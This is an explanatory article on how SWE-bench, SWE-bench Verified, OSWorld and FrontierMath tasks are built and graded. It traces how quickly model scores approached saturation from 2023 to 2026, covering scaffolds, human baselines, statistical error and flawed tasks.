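# How fast SWE-bench, OSWorld and FrontierMath saturated, and why

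## What the tests ask and how an answer becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. SWE-bench, OSWorld and FrontierMath are widely used to test large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. A group based mainly at Princeton University released SWE-bench, a set of bugs and feature requests from real software projects, in October 2023. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere released OSWorld, a collection of everyday desktop computer tasks, in April 2024. Later that year, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Models' scores on all three started very low and rose quickly. The three scores measure different things, because the benchmarks use different tasks and different methods of checking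 answers.

### Questions and environments

Older benchmarks for language models mostly work like exams. In a static question set, the model receives one question and gives one reply, and a program compares the reply with a stored key. A toy item might ask which planet in the solar system has the shortest day and offer Mars, Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune. A model that answers "Jupiter" gets the point, and its score is the share of items it gets right. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a far harder test of this type. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual tasks as text-only, easy to grade, and doable by human experts in several hours.

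An agentic benchmark places the model in a software environment, such as a copy of a code repository or a virtual computer, and lets it act many times before a program grades the result. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formalises this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe decisions made with partial information. At step *t*, the environment is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>* and the model receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, such as a screenshot. The model responds with an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, such as a mouse click, and the environment moves to a new state *s<sub>t+1</sub>*. The loop runs until the model signals that it has finished or reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15 in their first experiments. A reward function then scores the outcome between 0 and 1.

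A language model only produces text, so a program called a scaffold, or harness, connects it to the environment. The scaffold supplies the instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model writes, passes back the results and ends the run. A score on an agentic benchmark therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) give the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which rose from 62.3% to 70.2% on a 500-task version of SWE-bench when it ran in a custom scaffold. The maintainers of SWE-bench run a separate "Bash Only" comparison for this reason. Their main leaderboard ranks whole systems of any design, so it is a poor guide to the models inside them.

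### SWE-bench: repairing a repository

Programmers who use GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code, file a bug report or feature request as an "issue". Someone with a fix submits it as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers merge the change if they accept it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects in the programming language Python. It kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that run a piece of the code and check the result. It then ran those tests before and after the human fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The projects are astropy, Django, Flask, Matplotlib, Pylint, pytest, Requests, scikit-learn, seaborn, Sphinx, SymPy and xarray. Django supplies 850 of the tasks,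 while Flask supplies 11.

One SWE-bench task concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a sound task. The model receives the issue text and the whole repository as it stood before the fix, but not the human solution or the tests. It has to find the fault and write a patch, a file that specifies which lines to remove and add.

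To grade the patch, a program restores the original repository, installs the project, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's changes and runs all the tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the SymPy task, the test checks that `kernS` returns the right value for the expression in the bug report. Pass-to-pass tests are regression tests, which cover features that already worked. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A task counts as solved only when every test of both kinds passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks an older feature gets no credit. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

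SWE-bench's creators, Jimenez and colleagues, asked models for a patch in a single reply. They used a keyword search to pick files from the repository and pasted them into the prompt beside the issue. Later testers kept the same tasks but made the test agentic by putting models in a loop with tools. In the set-up that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* documents for 2026, the model uses a command line and file-editing tools, taking one action at a time and reading the output. The testers block network access and delete all project history later than the issue, since a model could otherwise look up the human solution. Part of the difference between a 2023 score and a 2026 score therefore comes from the move from one reply to many steps.

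Most recent scores also refer to a different selection of tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI and the original team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by professional developers, because some of the original tasks were close to impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. OpenAI recruited 93 experienced Python developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three people on each. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how far the tests would reject valid solutions, and they could also flag other serious problems. OpenAI removed a task if any of its three reviewers gave a rating of 2 or 3. The screening removed 68.3% of the sample, which OpenAI called probably overzealous. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many of the longest as it could and drew the others at random.

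GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 16% of the full SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the best open-source scaffold, so the two versions need separate curves. Verified scores also don't always cover the same 500 tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 tasks to test GPT-5.

### OSWorld: leaving a computer in the right state

Each OSWorld task begins with an instruction and a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. The machine runs Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, with programs such as the LibreOffice office suite, the Chrome browser and the GIMP image editor. Epoch AI's review of the benchmark reproduces a task in which a slide presentation is already open and the instruction reads, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

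The scaffold gives the model a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text listing of the elements on screen, with their names and positions), or both. The model answers with short pieces of Python code that operate the mouse and keyboard. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks at one point on the screen, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies whatever the model has selected. Three further commands let the model wait, declare the task finished, or declare it infeasible. Xie and colleagues included 30 impossible tasks, for which "infeasible" is the correct answer. These typically ask for a feature that the program lacks.

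Once the model stops, a script inspects the machine. "Getter" functions retrieve the relevant evidence, such as the saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and an evaluation function compares it with the state the instruction requires. The tasks are too varied for one rule, so Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions for their 369 tasks. Testers usually run 361, because eight tasks need a Google Drive account. The reward function can also give partial credit, which SWE-bench never does.

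OSWorld grades the final state, regardless of how the model reached it. One task is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above. A person would do this by clicking and typing, but a model can get full credit by writing a script that edits the file directly. A high OSWorld score is therefore stronger evidence that a model can complete simple desktop tasks than that it can use a graphical interface.

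### FrontierMath: one hard problem, one checkable answer

FrontierMath falls between the exam and agentic formats. The model receives one problem and must give one answer, as in an exam, but it can work over many steps and run Python code. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* limits the model to one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and forces it to submit an answer after 660,000.

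A FrontierMath answer is a small Python function, `answer()`, that takes no input and returns the result, often an integer or a symbolic expression. It can run for up to 30 seconds. A correct result earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 281718171540 as the correct answer to one public problem in its first released wording. Answers like this are hard to guess, so blind guessing scores about zero, against 25% on a test with four options per question.

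Since a revision in June 2026, FrontierMath has held 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch AI has published twelve of them as samples and normally reports scores on the rest. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset. Tier 1 is roughly undergraduate level and Tier 2 graduate level. A table in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts Tier 3 at about research level, but its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* uses that description only for Tier 4 and places the top of Tier 3 within reach of an advanced graduate student. Specialists can spend weeks on a Tier 4 problem.

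FrontierMath problems draw on research-level mathematics, but each answer is a single value that a computer can check. This is the main objection in the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. The essay compares the benchmark with the AIME, a contest for students in which every answer is an integer, and argues that such problems usually reward different skills from those needed for proofs or for the work of mathematicians. The grading can still be accurate, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model could prove the result. A model that computes small cases, spots a pattern and extrapolates correctly gets the same credit as one that could. Because the model only has to produce an answer, FrontierMath is more like GPQA than OSWorld, where the model has to change something in its environment.

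A published score normally describes one run, with one attempt at each problem. The share of problems that any model has ever solved is much higher. In October 2025, the best single run on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 solved 29% of the problems, but 57% had been solved at least once, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025).

### What saturation means

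A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the scores no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the extreme case, in which a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, so the benchmark doesn't measure the difference between them. Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest attainable score, which may be below 100% because some tasks have faulty tests or answer keys that would fail even a perfect solver.

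People often call other milestones saturation, such as a model passing the human baseline, which is the score people got on the same tasks under stated conditions. OSWorld's baseline of 72.36% comes from computer science students who had never used the software. A model that scored 75% would beat them but could still have plenty of room to improve. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said only that it expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks.

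The human baseline on FrontierMath depends heavily on the test conditions and how the results are counted. Epoch AI invited about forty strong mathematics students and specialists to a competition at MIT, split them into eight teams, and gave each team four and a half hours and internet access for 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. Adjusting for the mix of difficulty in the full benchmark raises those figures to about 30% and 52%, and Epoch AI put the baseline somewhere between 30% and 50%. It had doubts about the adjustment, and the same method did overestimate OpenAI's o4-mini, predicting 37% when the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark. Even by the highest of these figures, a model could outscore the teams with about half of FrontierMath still unsolved.

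The meaning of a round score such as 90% depends on the highest score a model can legitimately reach. Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that between 5% and 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were invalid. If they were right, the highest legitimate score would be between 90% and 95%, and a model at 90% could gain at most five more points, compared with ten on a benchmark with no invalid tasks.

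Top models can also become statistically indistinguishable long before they approach the ceiling. In October 2025 GPT-5 Pro set a record on Tier 4 of FrontierMath by solving six of 48 problems, or 13%, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that the gap was not statistically significant. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is 4.8 percentage points, while one problem is worth 2.1 points. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a model at 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a one-point lead there is also weak evidence that one model is better. Researchers have built a statistical index of saturation on this kind of comparison, but overlapping error margins alone don't show that a benchmark is saturated. Two models that tie at 13% would probably separate on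 a larger set of equally hard problems, whereas separating two that tie at the ceiling requires harder problems.

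## SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified scores, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues reported that the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, or about 45. Scores rose several-fold within six months, once developers let models use tools in a loop instead of asking for a single reply. In March 2024, the startup Cognition reported that its coding agent Devin solved 13.86% of a random quarter of the tasks. In April, a Princeton group released SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold that let GPT-4 solve about 12% of the full set.

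By August 2024, GPT-4o had scored 16% on the full SWE-bench. On 13 August OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 tasks, and the leading developers switched to it. They therefore stopped reporting results on the full set while scores were still low, and most results now called SWE-bench scores are from Verified.

The table lists the main steps. "Own" in the last column means that the developer ran the test with its own set-up.

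| Date | Model | Score | Tasks | Scaffold and attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | Full set | One reply, no tools |
| March 2024 | Devin | 13.86% | Random quarter of full set | Own |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | about 12% | Full set | SWE-agent |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 16% | Full set | Open-source scaffold |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Verified | Best open-source scaffold |
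| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 49.0% | Verified | Own |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 71.7% | Verified | Own |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | Verified, 489 of 500 | Own, simple scaffold |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | Verified | Own |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | Verified, 477 of 500 | Own |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | Verified | Own |
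| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Verified | Own |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | Verified | Own |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | Verified | Own |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Verified | Own, average of five runs |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | Verified | Own |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | Verified | Own |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95% | Verified | Own, average of five runs |
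| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Verified | Own, average of five runs |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Verified | Own, average of five runs |

### From 33% to 75%, August 2024 to August 2025

Scores on Verified started at 33.2%, with GPT-4o. Ten weeks later Anthropic reported 49.0% for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 at 71.7%, but the public could not use it until the following April. Scores for publicly available models rose more steadily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 60% in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 72.7% in May, and GPT-5 reached 74.9% in August.

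Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, which collects Anthropic's announcements, shows the Claude family's score rising 9 points from one result to the next, from 63.7% to 72.7%. The next four Claude results in that list added a total of 8.72 points over nine months.

### The slow stretch, August 2025 to April 2026

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It blames the remaining failures on the dataset rather than the limits of the models, because many of the tests rejected correct fixes and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

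All six points of that rise came in the first three and a half months. Claude Opus 4.5 set the record of 80.9% on 24 November 2025. The two leading models that followed in February, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% and 80.6%, according to There's An AI For That, a site that collects benchmark results. The site also lists two Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max, at 80.2% and 80.4%. These five models, from four companies, are within 0.7 percentage points of each other, or three to four tasks. The standard error of a single score in this range is about 1.8 points, so Verified scores could not rank them.

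A prompt change reversed the order of the top two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Keenable lists Opus 4.6 at 81.42%, half a point above Opus 4.5, and notes that Anthropic had modified the prompt. In its later comparison tables, Anthropic used 80.8% for Opus 4.6, a tenth of a point below Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.5 scores nearly as high as its 80.9% with a different scaffold. *Claude Sonnet 5*, a post by Verdent, which sells a coding agent, lists a score of 79.2% for the model with Live-SWE-agent.

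### From 81% to 96%, April to July 2026

Six weeks after OpenAI's withdrawal, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 93.9% of Verified's 500 tasks, averaged over five runs. It left about 30 tasks unsolved, compared with about 96 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. After excluding tasks whose fixes may have been memorised, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview still led Opus 4.6 by a wide margin.

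Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Its next public release, Opus 4.7, came nine days later and was weaker. Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6, according to the technology site All Things How, which cites the model's system card. Anthropic said in its announcement that the improvement also held without the tasks that showed signs of memorisation. Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May and scored 88.6%, a gain of one point.

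The next large step came on 9 June, when Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that hand some requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says this is why Fable 5 scores slightly lower on certain benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports the highest score in the series, 96.0%, which means the model fails about 20 of the 500 tasks in a typical run.

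Epoch AI's own runs show a smaller rise over the part of this period that they cover. Epoch AI measured 79% for Opus 4.6, 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83% for Opus 4.7. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the score rose 4 points in Epoch AI's runs and 6.8 in Anthropic's, so the size of the improvement depends on the set-up. Because 83% is Epoch AI's highest score on the benchmark, the part of the curve above 90% comes only from Anthropic's figures.

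### Which scores can be compared

The rise from Claude 2's 1.96% to Opus 5's 96.0% overstates how much the models improved, because the test also changed. The move to Verified alone roughly doubled GPT-4o's score. The SWE-bench site also lists Lite, a 300-task version that its maintainers selected to make testing cheaper, and scores on it don't belong on the curve for either SWE-bench or Verified.

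Verified scores are not all based on the same number of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been reported at both 62.3% and 63.7%, and the task count can explain the difference. Anthropic ran 489 tasks, and 63.7% of 489 is about 311. Counting the eleven missing tasks as failures gives 311 out of 500, or 62.2%, which is 0.1 points below the lower figure.

GPT-5's score is less certain because OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 solved about 357 of them. Its score on all 500 would have been about 71% if it had failed the other 23, and about 76% if it had solved them. OpenAI's figure for the slow stretch compares GPT-5's score on the 477 tasks with Opus 4.5's score on all 500, so the true gain could be anywhere from about five to nine points.

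Leaving tasks out often makes little difference. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks, and it calculated that dropping them would move GPT-5 mini's score on the maintainers' leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one earlier run had solved 11 of those 16, so they are not unusually hard. In the worst case, a model that solved everything else and failed all 16 would lose 3.2 points. That matters little at 60% but a good deal above 90%, where model generations differ by less than 3.2 points.

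The number of attempts can have a larger effect. Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one attempt per task and 82.0% with parallel compute, in which the model makes several attempts and a selection step picks one to submit. Verdent compares these scores with 69.8% for the same model from Vals AI, an independent tester that runs every model on one standard scaffold. The three scores span 12 points, twice the rise that OpenAI reported for the whole slow stretch. Anthropic's five-run averages, unlike parallel compute, give the model one attempt per task in each run, and averaging only evens out the luck between runs.

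Testers also change their own methods. On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and environments and raised its token limits, and scores improved significantly. It re-ran the key models and now plots only results from the new version by default. A chart combining the old and new results would show a jump in February 2026 caused by the change in method.

### Months to 50%, 80% and 90%

The times here are counted from the release of Verified on 13 August 2024 and use only the developers' scores in the table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within a point of 50% after ten weeks, and the o3 preview passed 50% after four months. After six months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet became the first model in public use to pass 50%. Opus 4.5 passed 80% after 15 months. Anthropic had already reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, after nine months, but that score used parallel compute. Mythos Preview passed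 90% after just under 20 months, and Fable 5 became the first model in general use to do so after 22 months.

Verified's tasks had been public as part of SWE-bench since October 2023. Scores reached 80% about 25 months after that date and 90% after about 30 months. This count is better for judging how long the tasks had been available to copy or train on, while the count from Verified's release is better for judging how long it was useful as a measure. The full set has no dates for any of the three marks, because the leading developers stopped reporting scores on it while theirs were still below 20%.

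The first single-attempt score above 80% came eleven months after the o3 preview, and the first above 90% came four and a half months later. If progress had been slowing steadily, the intervals would have lengthened as scores neared the top of the scale.

### Was the slowdown mistaken for the end of the curve?

Part of the apparent slowdown in 2025 comes from measuring progress in percentage points. As scores rise, fewer tasks remain to be solved, so the same rate of improvement adds fewer points. The share of tasks left unsolved is a fairer measure. It fell from 66.8% with GPT-4o to 25.1% a year later with GPT-5 in August 2025, halving about every eight months. It then fell to 19.1% with Opus 4.5 in November, a rate of halving about every nine months. Given the doubt over GPT-5's missing tasks, those rates are indistinguishable. By this measure, progress hardly slowed before late November.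 It then stopped for four and a half months, and OpenAI's six-month window included most of that pause.

Scores later rose well past the pause just above 80%, to 93.9% for Mythos Preview and 96.0% for Opus 5. The pause had looked like a possible ceiling because models from several companies had similar scores, as one would expect if the remaining tasks were impossible. OpenAI's audit also found faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, which would cap scores near 84% if no model could pass the faulty tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of tasks were flawed, which on the same assumption would put the cap between 90% and 95%, slightly below Opus 5's score.

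Keenable mistook the slowdown for the end of progress. Its article's title includes the phrase "then the climb got hard", and the last and smallest step in its table is the half-point from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Keenable checked the table through 28 August 2026 but left out the models for which Anthropic had already published scores of 93.9%, 95.5% and 96.0%, which contradict the title.

OpenAI, by contrast, argued that further gains would increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, not that scores would stop rising. A later rise is consistent with that argument, so the 2026 scores cannot settle whether OpenAI was right to withdraw. They do show that a run of near-identical scores around 81% was poor evidence that models could not score higher on Verified.

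### Who stopped using Verified

OpenAI was the first large developer in this series to stop using Verified. It urged other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, as an interim replacement. As a result, Anthropic's comparison tables from April and June 2026 have no Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The record from April onwards mainly compares Claude models with earlier Claude models, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's models made the same jump.

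Anthropic kept running SWE-bench Verified but gave it less prominence. It included Verified in its main results table in June, but in July it reported Opus 5's 96.0% only in the text. By then, Anthropic had declared the science test GPQA Diamond saturated, with Mythos 5 at 94.1%, and said it planned to stop reporting it. It made no such announcement about Verified, where Mythos 5 scored slightly higher.

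Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed", though it was still testing new models on it in the spring of 2026. Stanford's AIMS database, which holds results for 134 systems on all 500 tasks, marks Verified's saturation status as "No". Neither label is dated. They can both be right, since a benchmark with faulty tasks can still separate a wide range of weaker systems. Verified now does little to separate the strongest models, with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 scoring within one percentage point, or five tasks, of each other.

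## OSWorld scores, 2024 to 2026

The best score on OSWorld rose from about 12% in April 2024 to 90% in July 2026. As with SWE-bench, these scores come from different set-ups. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, revised the tasks in July 2025 and now calls the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. The lab checks some scores, and developers report others themselves. The checked scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the maintainers' results up to 7 August 2026.

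The maintainers sort entries into three types, which Xie and colleagues define on the project's site. A general model can do many jobs besides operating a computer, while developers train a specialised model for that job alone. An agentic framework, or agent system, combines one or more models in a workflow. Often one model plans the work and another finds the right place to click.

| Date | System | Type | Score | Checked by maintainers |
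|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | General | 12.24% | Yes (original tasks) |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Specialised | 32.6% | No (original tasks) |
| 28 July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 43.9% | Yes |
| 4 August 2025 | CoACT-1 | Agent system | 60.8% | Yes |
| 4 October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | Agent system, ten attempts | 69.9% | Yes |
| 31 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 62.9% | Yes |
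| 11 December 2025 | Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Agent system, ten attempts | 72.6% | Yes |
| 25 February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Opus 4.5 | Agent system | 74.5% | Yes |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | General | 75.0% | No |
| 20 April 2026 | Holo3 | Specialised | 80.4% | Yes |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Opus 4.7 | Agent system | 83.6% | Yes |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 83.4% | No |
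| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | General | 85.0% | No |
| 25 July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Agent system | 90.2% | Yes |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | General | 86.0% | Yes |

### From 12% to 61%, April 2024 to August 2025

The first scores were close to the 8.1% a program would get by declaring every task infeasible, since 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible. GPT-4 scored 12.24% by reading the accessibility tree. When Xie and colleagues gave models only screenshots, the best score was 5.80%. The most common problem was inaccurate clicks, which occurred in more than 75% of the 550 failed attempts they sampled, often after the model had written down a sound plan.

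The first models built to operate computers did much better. Operator scored 32.6% and an agent from the company Simular scored 34.5%, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks. Operator had a limit of 50 steps, however, while Xie and colleagues had allowed only 15.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports more than 300 fixes and new runs of the leading systems. General models scored 35–44%, specialised models 25–40% and agent systems 45–61%. CoACT-1, an agent system from Salesforce and two American universities, scored highest.

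Epoch AI warned that such revisions can make models appear to improve, because a repaired task may be easier to pass. The three models with scores on both versions all scored lower after the revision. The model behind Operator fell from 32.6% to 31.3% with the same step limit, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models fell from 8.8% to 5.0% and from 5.9% to 3.9%. The comparison is rough because the developers reported the earlier scores and the maintainers reported the later ones, but it provides no evidence that the revision produced the jump to 61%.

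### Past 72% and 80%, December 2025 to August 2026

Agent S3, Simular's later system, was the first on the maintainers' leaderboard to pass the human baseline of 72.36%. It passed by a quarter of a point, less than one task is worth, and had ten attempts at each task. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent passed the baseline with a single attempt at each task in February 2026.

GPT-5.4 was among the first general models to score above the student baseline. The Next Web (2026) reported its score of 75.0% on 5 March, the day the model was released. This was 2.6 points higher than the students' score, but the standard error of a score in this range is about 2.3 points on 361 tasks, so the lead was weak evidence that the model was better than the students.

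OpenAI compared GPT-5.4's score with 47.3% for GPT-5.2, but some of that gain may come from sharper screenshots. In the same announcement, OpenAI raised its score for GPT-5.3-Codex from 64.7% to 74.0% after a new setting let the model see screenshots at their original resolution. It gave no revised score for GPT-5.2.

Holo3, a specialised model from H Company, averaged 80.4% over two runs in April. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, and gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* lists its score as 83.4%. A comparison table from the June launch of Claude Fable 5, reproduced by the review site CodingFleet, lists Fable 5 at 85.0%, GPT-5.5 at 78.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2%. The maintainers' leaderboard later listed Fable 5 at 86.0%, about four tasks higher, so this launch figure was not inflated.

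Intelligence Indeed, a company in Zhejiang, China, holds the 90.2% record. In the *Zhejiang Daily* article *用高频场景“养”出高效智能体*, Hu and Sun (2026) describe the system as a general model plus an engineering layer that manages the work. The founder attributes the score to the company's experience with error messages, stalled processes and unusual cases at more than 6,000 business customers.

### Where the human baseline comes from

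The computer science students who scored 72.36% had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. They took a median of 112 seconds per task, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. On 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark of website tasks, people working under the same conditions succeeded 88% of the time and took a median of 35 seconds.

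Most of the students' failures were on slow tasks. Xie and colleagues grouped the tasks by how long people took:

| Human time | Share of tasks | Human success |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 28.7% | 84.9% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 40.1% | 81.1% |
| Over 3 minutes | 30.2% | 49.6% |

The slowest group makes up less than a third of the tasks but accounts for about 56% of the failures. These tasks weren't necessarily long, because a student who gets stuck on a short task also takes a long time. Epoch AI suspects that students spent much of the extra time learning unfamiliar programs.

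Xie and colleagues mention frequent careless errors in repetitive work such as copying and editing spreadsheet cells, but they do not break the failures down by cause. Epoch AI assumes the causes are a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and invalid tasks.

The baseline therefore measures capable beginners on their first try. People who use these programs every day would probably score higher. The students also worked on the 2024 version of the tasks. XLANG Lab still used their score as its estimate of human performance in 2025, and OpenAI later compared GPT-5.4's result on the revised tasks with the same score. If the revisions removed faults that had made the students fail some tasks, the same students would score above 72% on the revised version.

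### How the type of system changes the pace

The best checked scores for each type of system give quite different curves:

| Type | 4 August 2025 | 31 October 2025 | 30 April 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 43.9% | 62.9% | 73.1% | 86.0% |
| Specialised model | 34.8% | 53.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Agent system, one attempt | 60.8% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 90.2% |
| Agent system, ten attempts | – | 69.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

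Over these twelve months, general models gained 42 points and single-attempt agent systems gained 29. Agent systems started 17 points ahead, but that lead had almost disappeared by October 2025. A chart that joined general models from 2024 to agent systems from August 2025 would show a much steeper early climb than a chart of general models alone. It would also show a slowdown in autumn 2025 that general models did not have.

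Early agent systems scored much higher than the models they used did alone. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone and 56.0% inside Simular's Agent S2.5, both with 100 steps. In the spring of 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent. The gain shrank from 33 points to about nine, partly because the newer model's higher score left less room for improvement. These are only two pairs, but they fit the narrowing gap in the table.

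Allowing repeated attempts raises scores by about seven points. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task and scored 69.9% when it could choose among ten. With Opus 4.5 it averaged 66.0% on single attempts, so it needed the extra attempts to pass the human baseline in December 2025.

Step limits can matter even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. GPT-4's 12.24% was also measured with a 15-step limit, and at that limit the rise over those 18 months is 31 points, compared with 51 if the 100-step score is used.

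The dates of the main milestones depend less on the type of system. Agent S3 passed the human baseline 20 months after April 2024, HIPPO Agent after 22 months and GPT-5.4 after 23. The first general model to pass the baseline on the maintainers' board was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, after 24 months. Holo3 passed 80% after 24 months, and Pointer Agent and Claude Opus 4.8 did so after 25. No general model reached 80% on the maintainers' board until July 2026, after 27 months.

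By any of these counts, scores took two to four months to rise from the human baseline to 80%. Intelligence Indeed passed 90% in the same month that general models passed 80% on the leaderboard.

### What the tasks contain

Epoch AI reviewed all 361 commonly used OSWorld tasks when the top score was almost 70%. One reviewer classified every task, and a second checked a random sample.

Most of the tasks are short, realistic jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI took its step counts from *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), which worked out the fewest clicks, text entries and keyboard commands that each task needs. The median is six, the number needed to fill the background of an open image with green. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, at 104 steps, is to mark multiple-choice exams and enter the results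 in a spreadsheet.

Nearly half of the tasks need little or no pointing and clicking. About 15%, or some 54 tasks, require only a terminal, such as forcing a frozen word processor to close. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the intended clicking with typed commands and Python scripts. Epoch AI found Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for spreadsheets on its own initiative, although its scaffold had no tool for running code. Some of the rise in scores may therefore reflect better programming, which SWE-bench already measures.

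About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend. Its grading script checks for items at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's pages, so a redesign would make every answer fail.

XLANG Lab also keeps editing the tasks. It changed about 10% of the instructions between the July 2025 revision and Epoch AI's review, so even OSWorld-Verified scores from different months are hard to compare.

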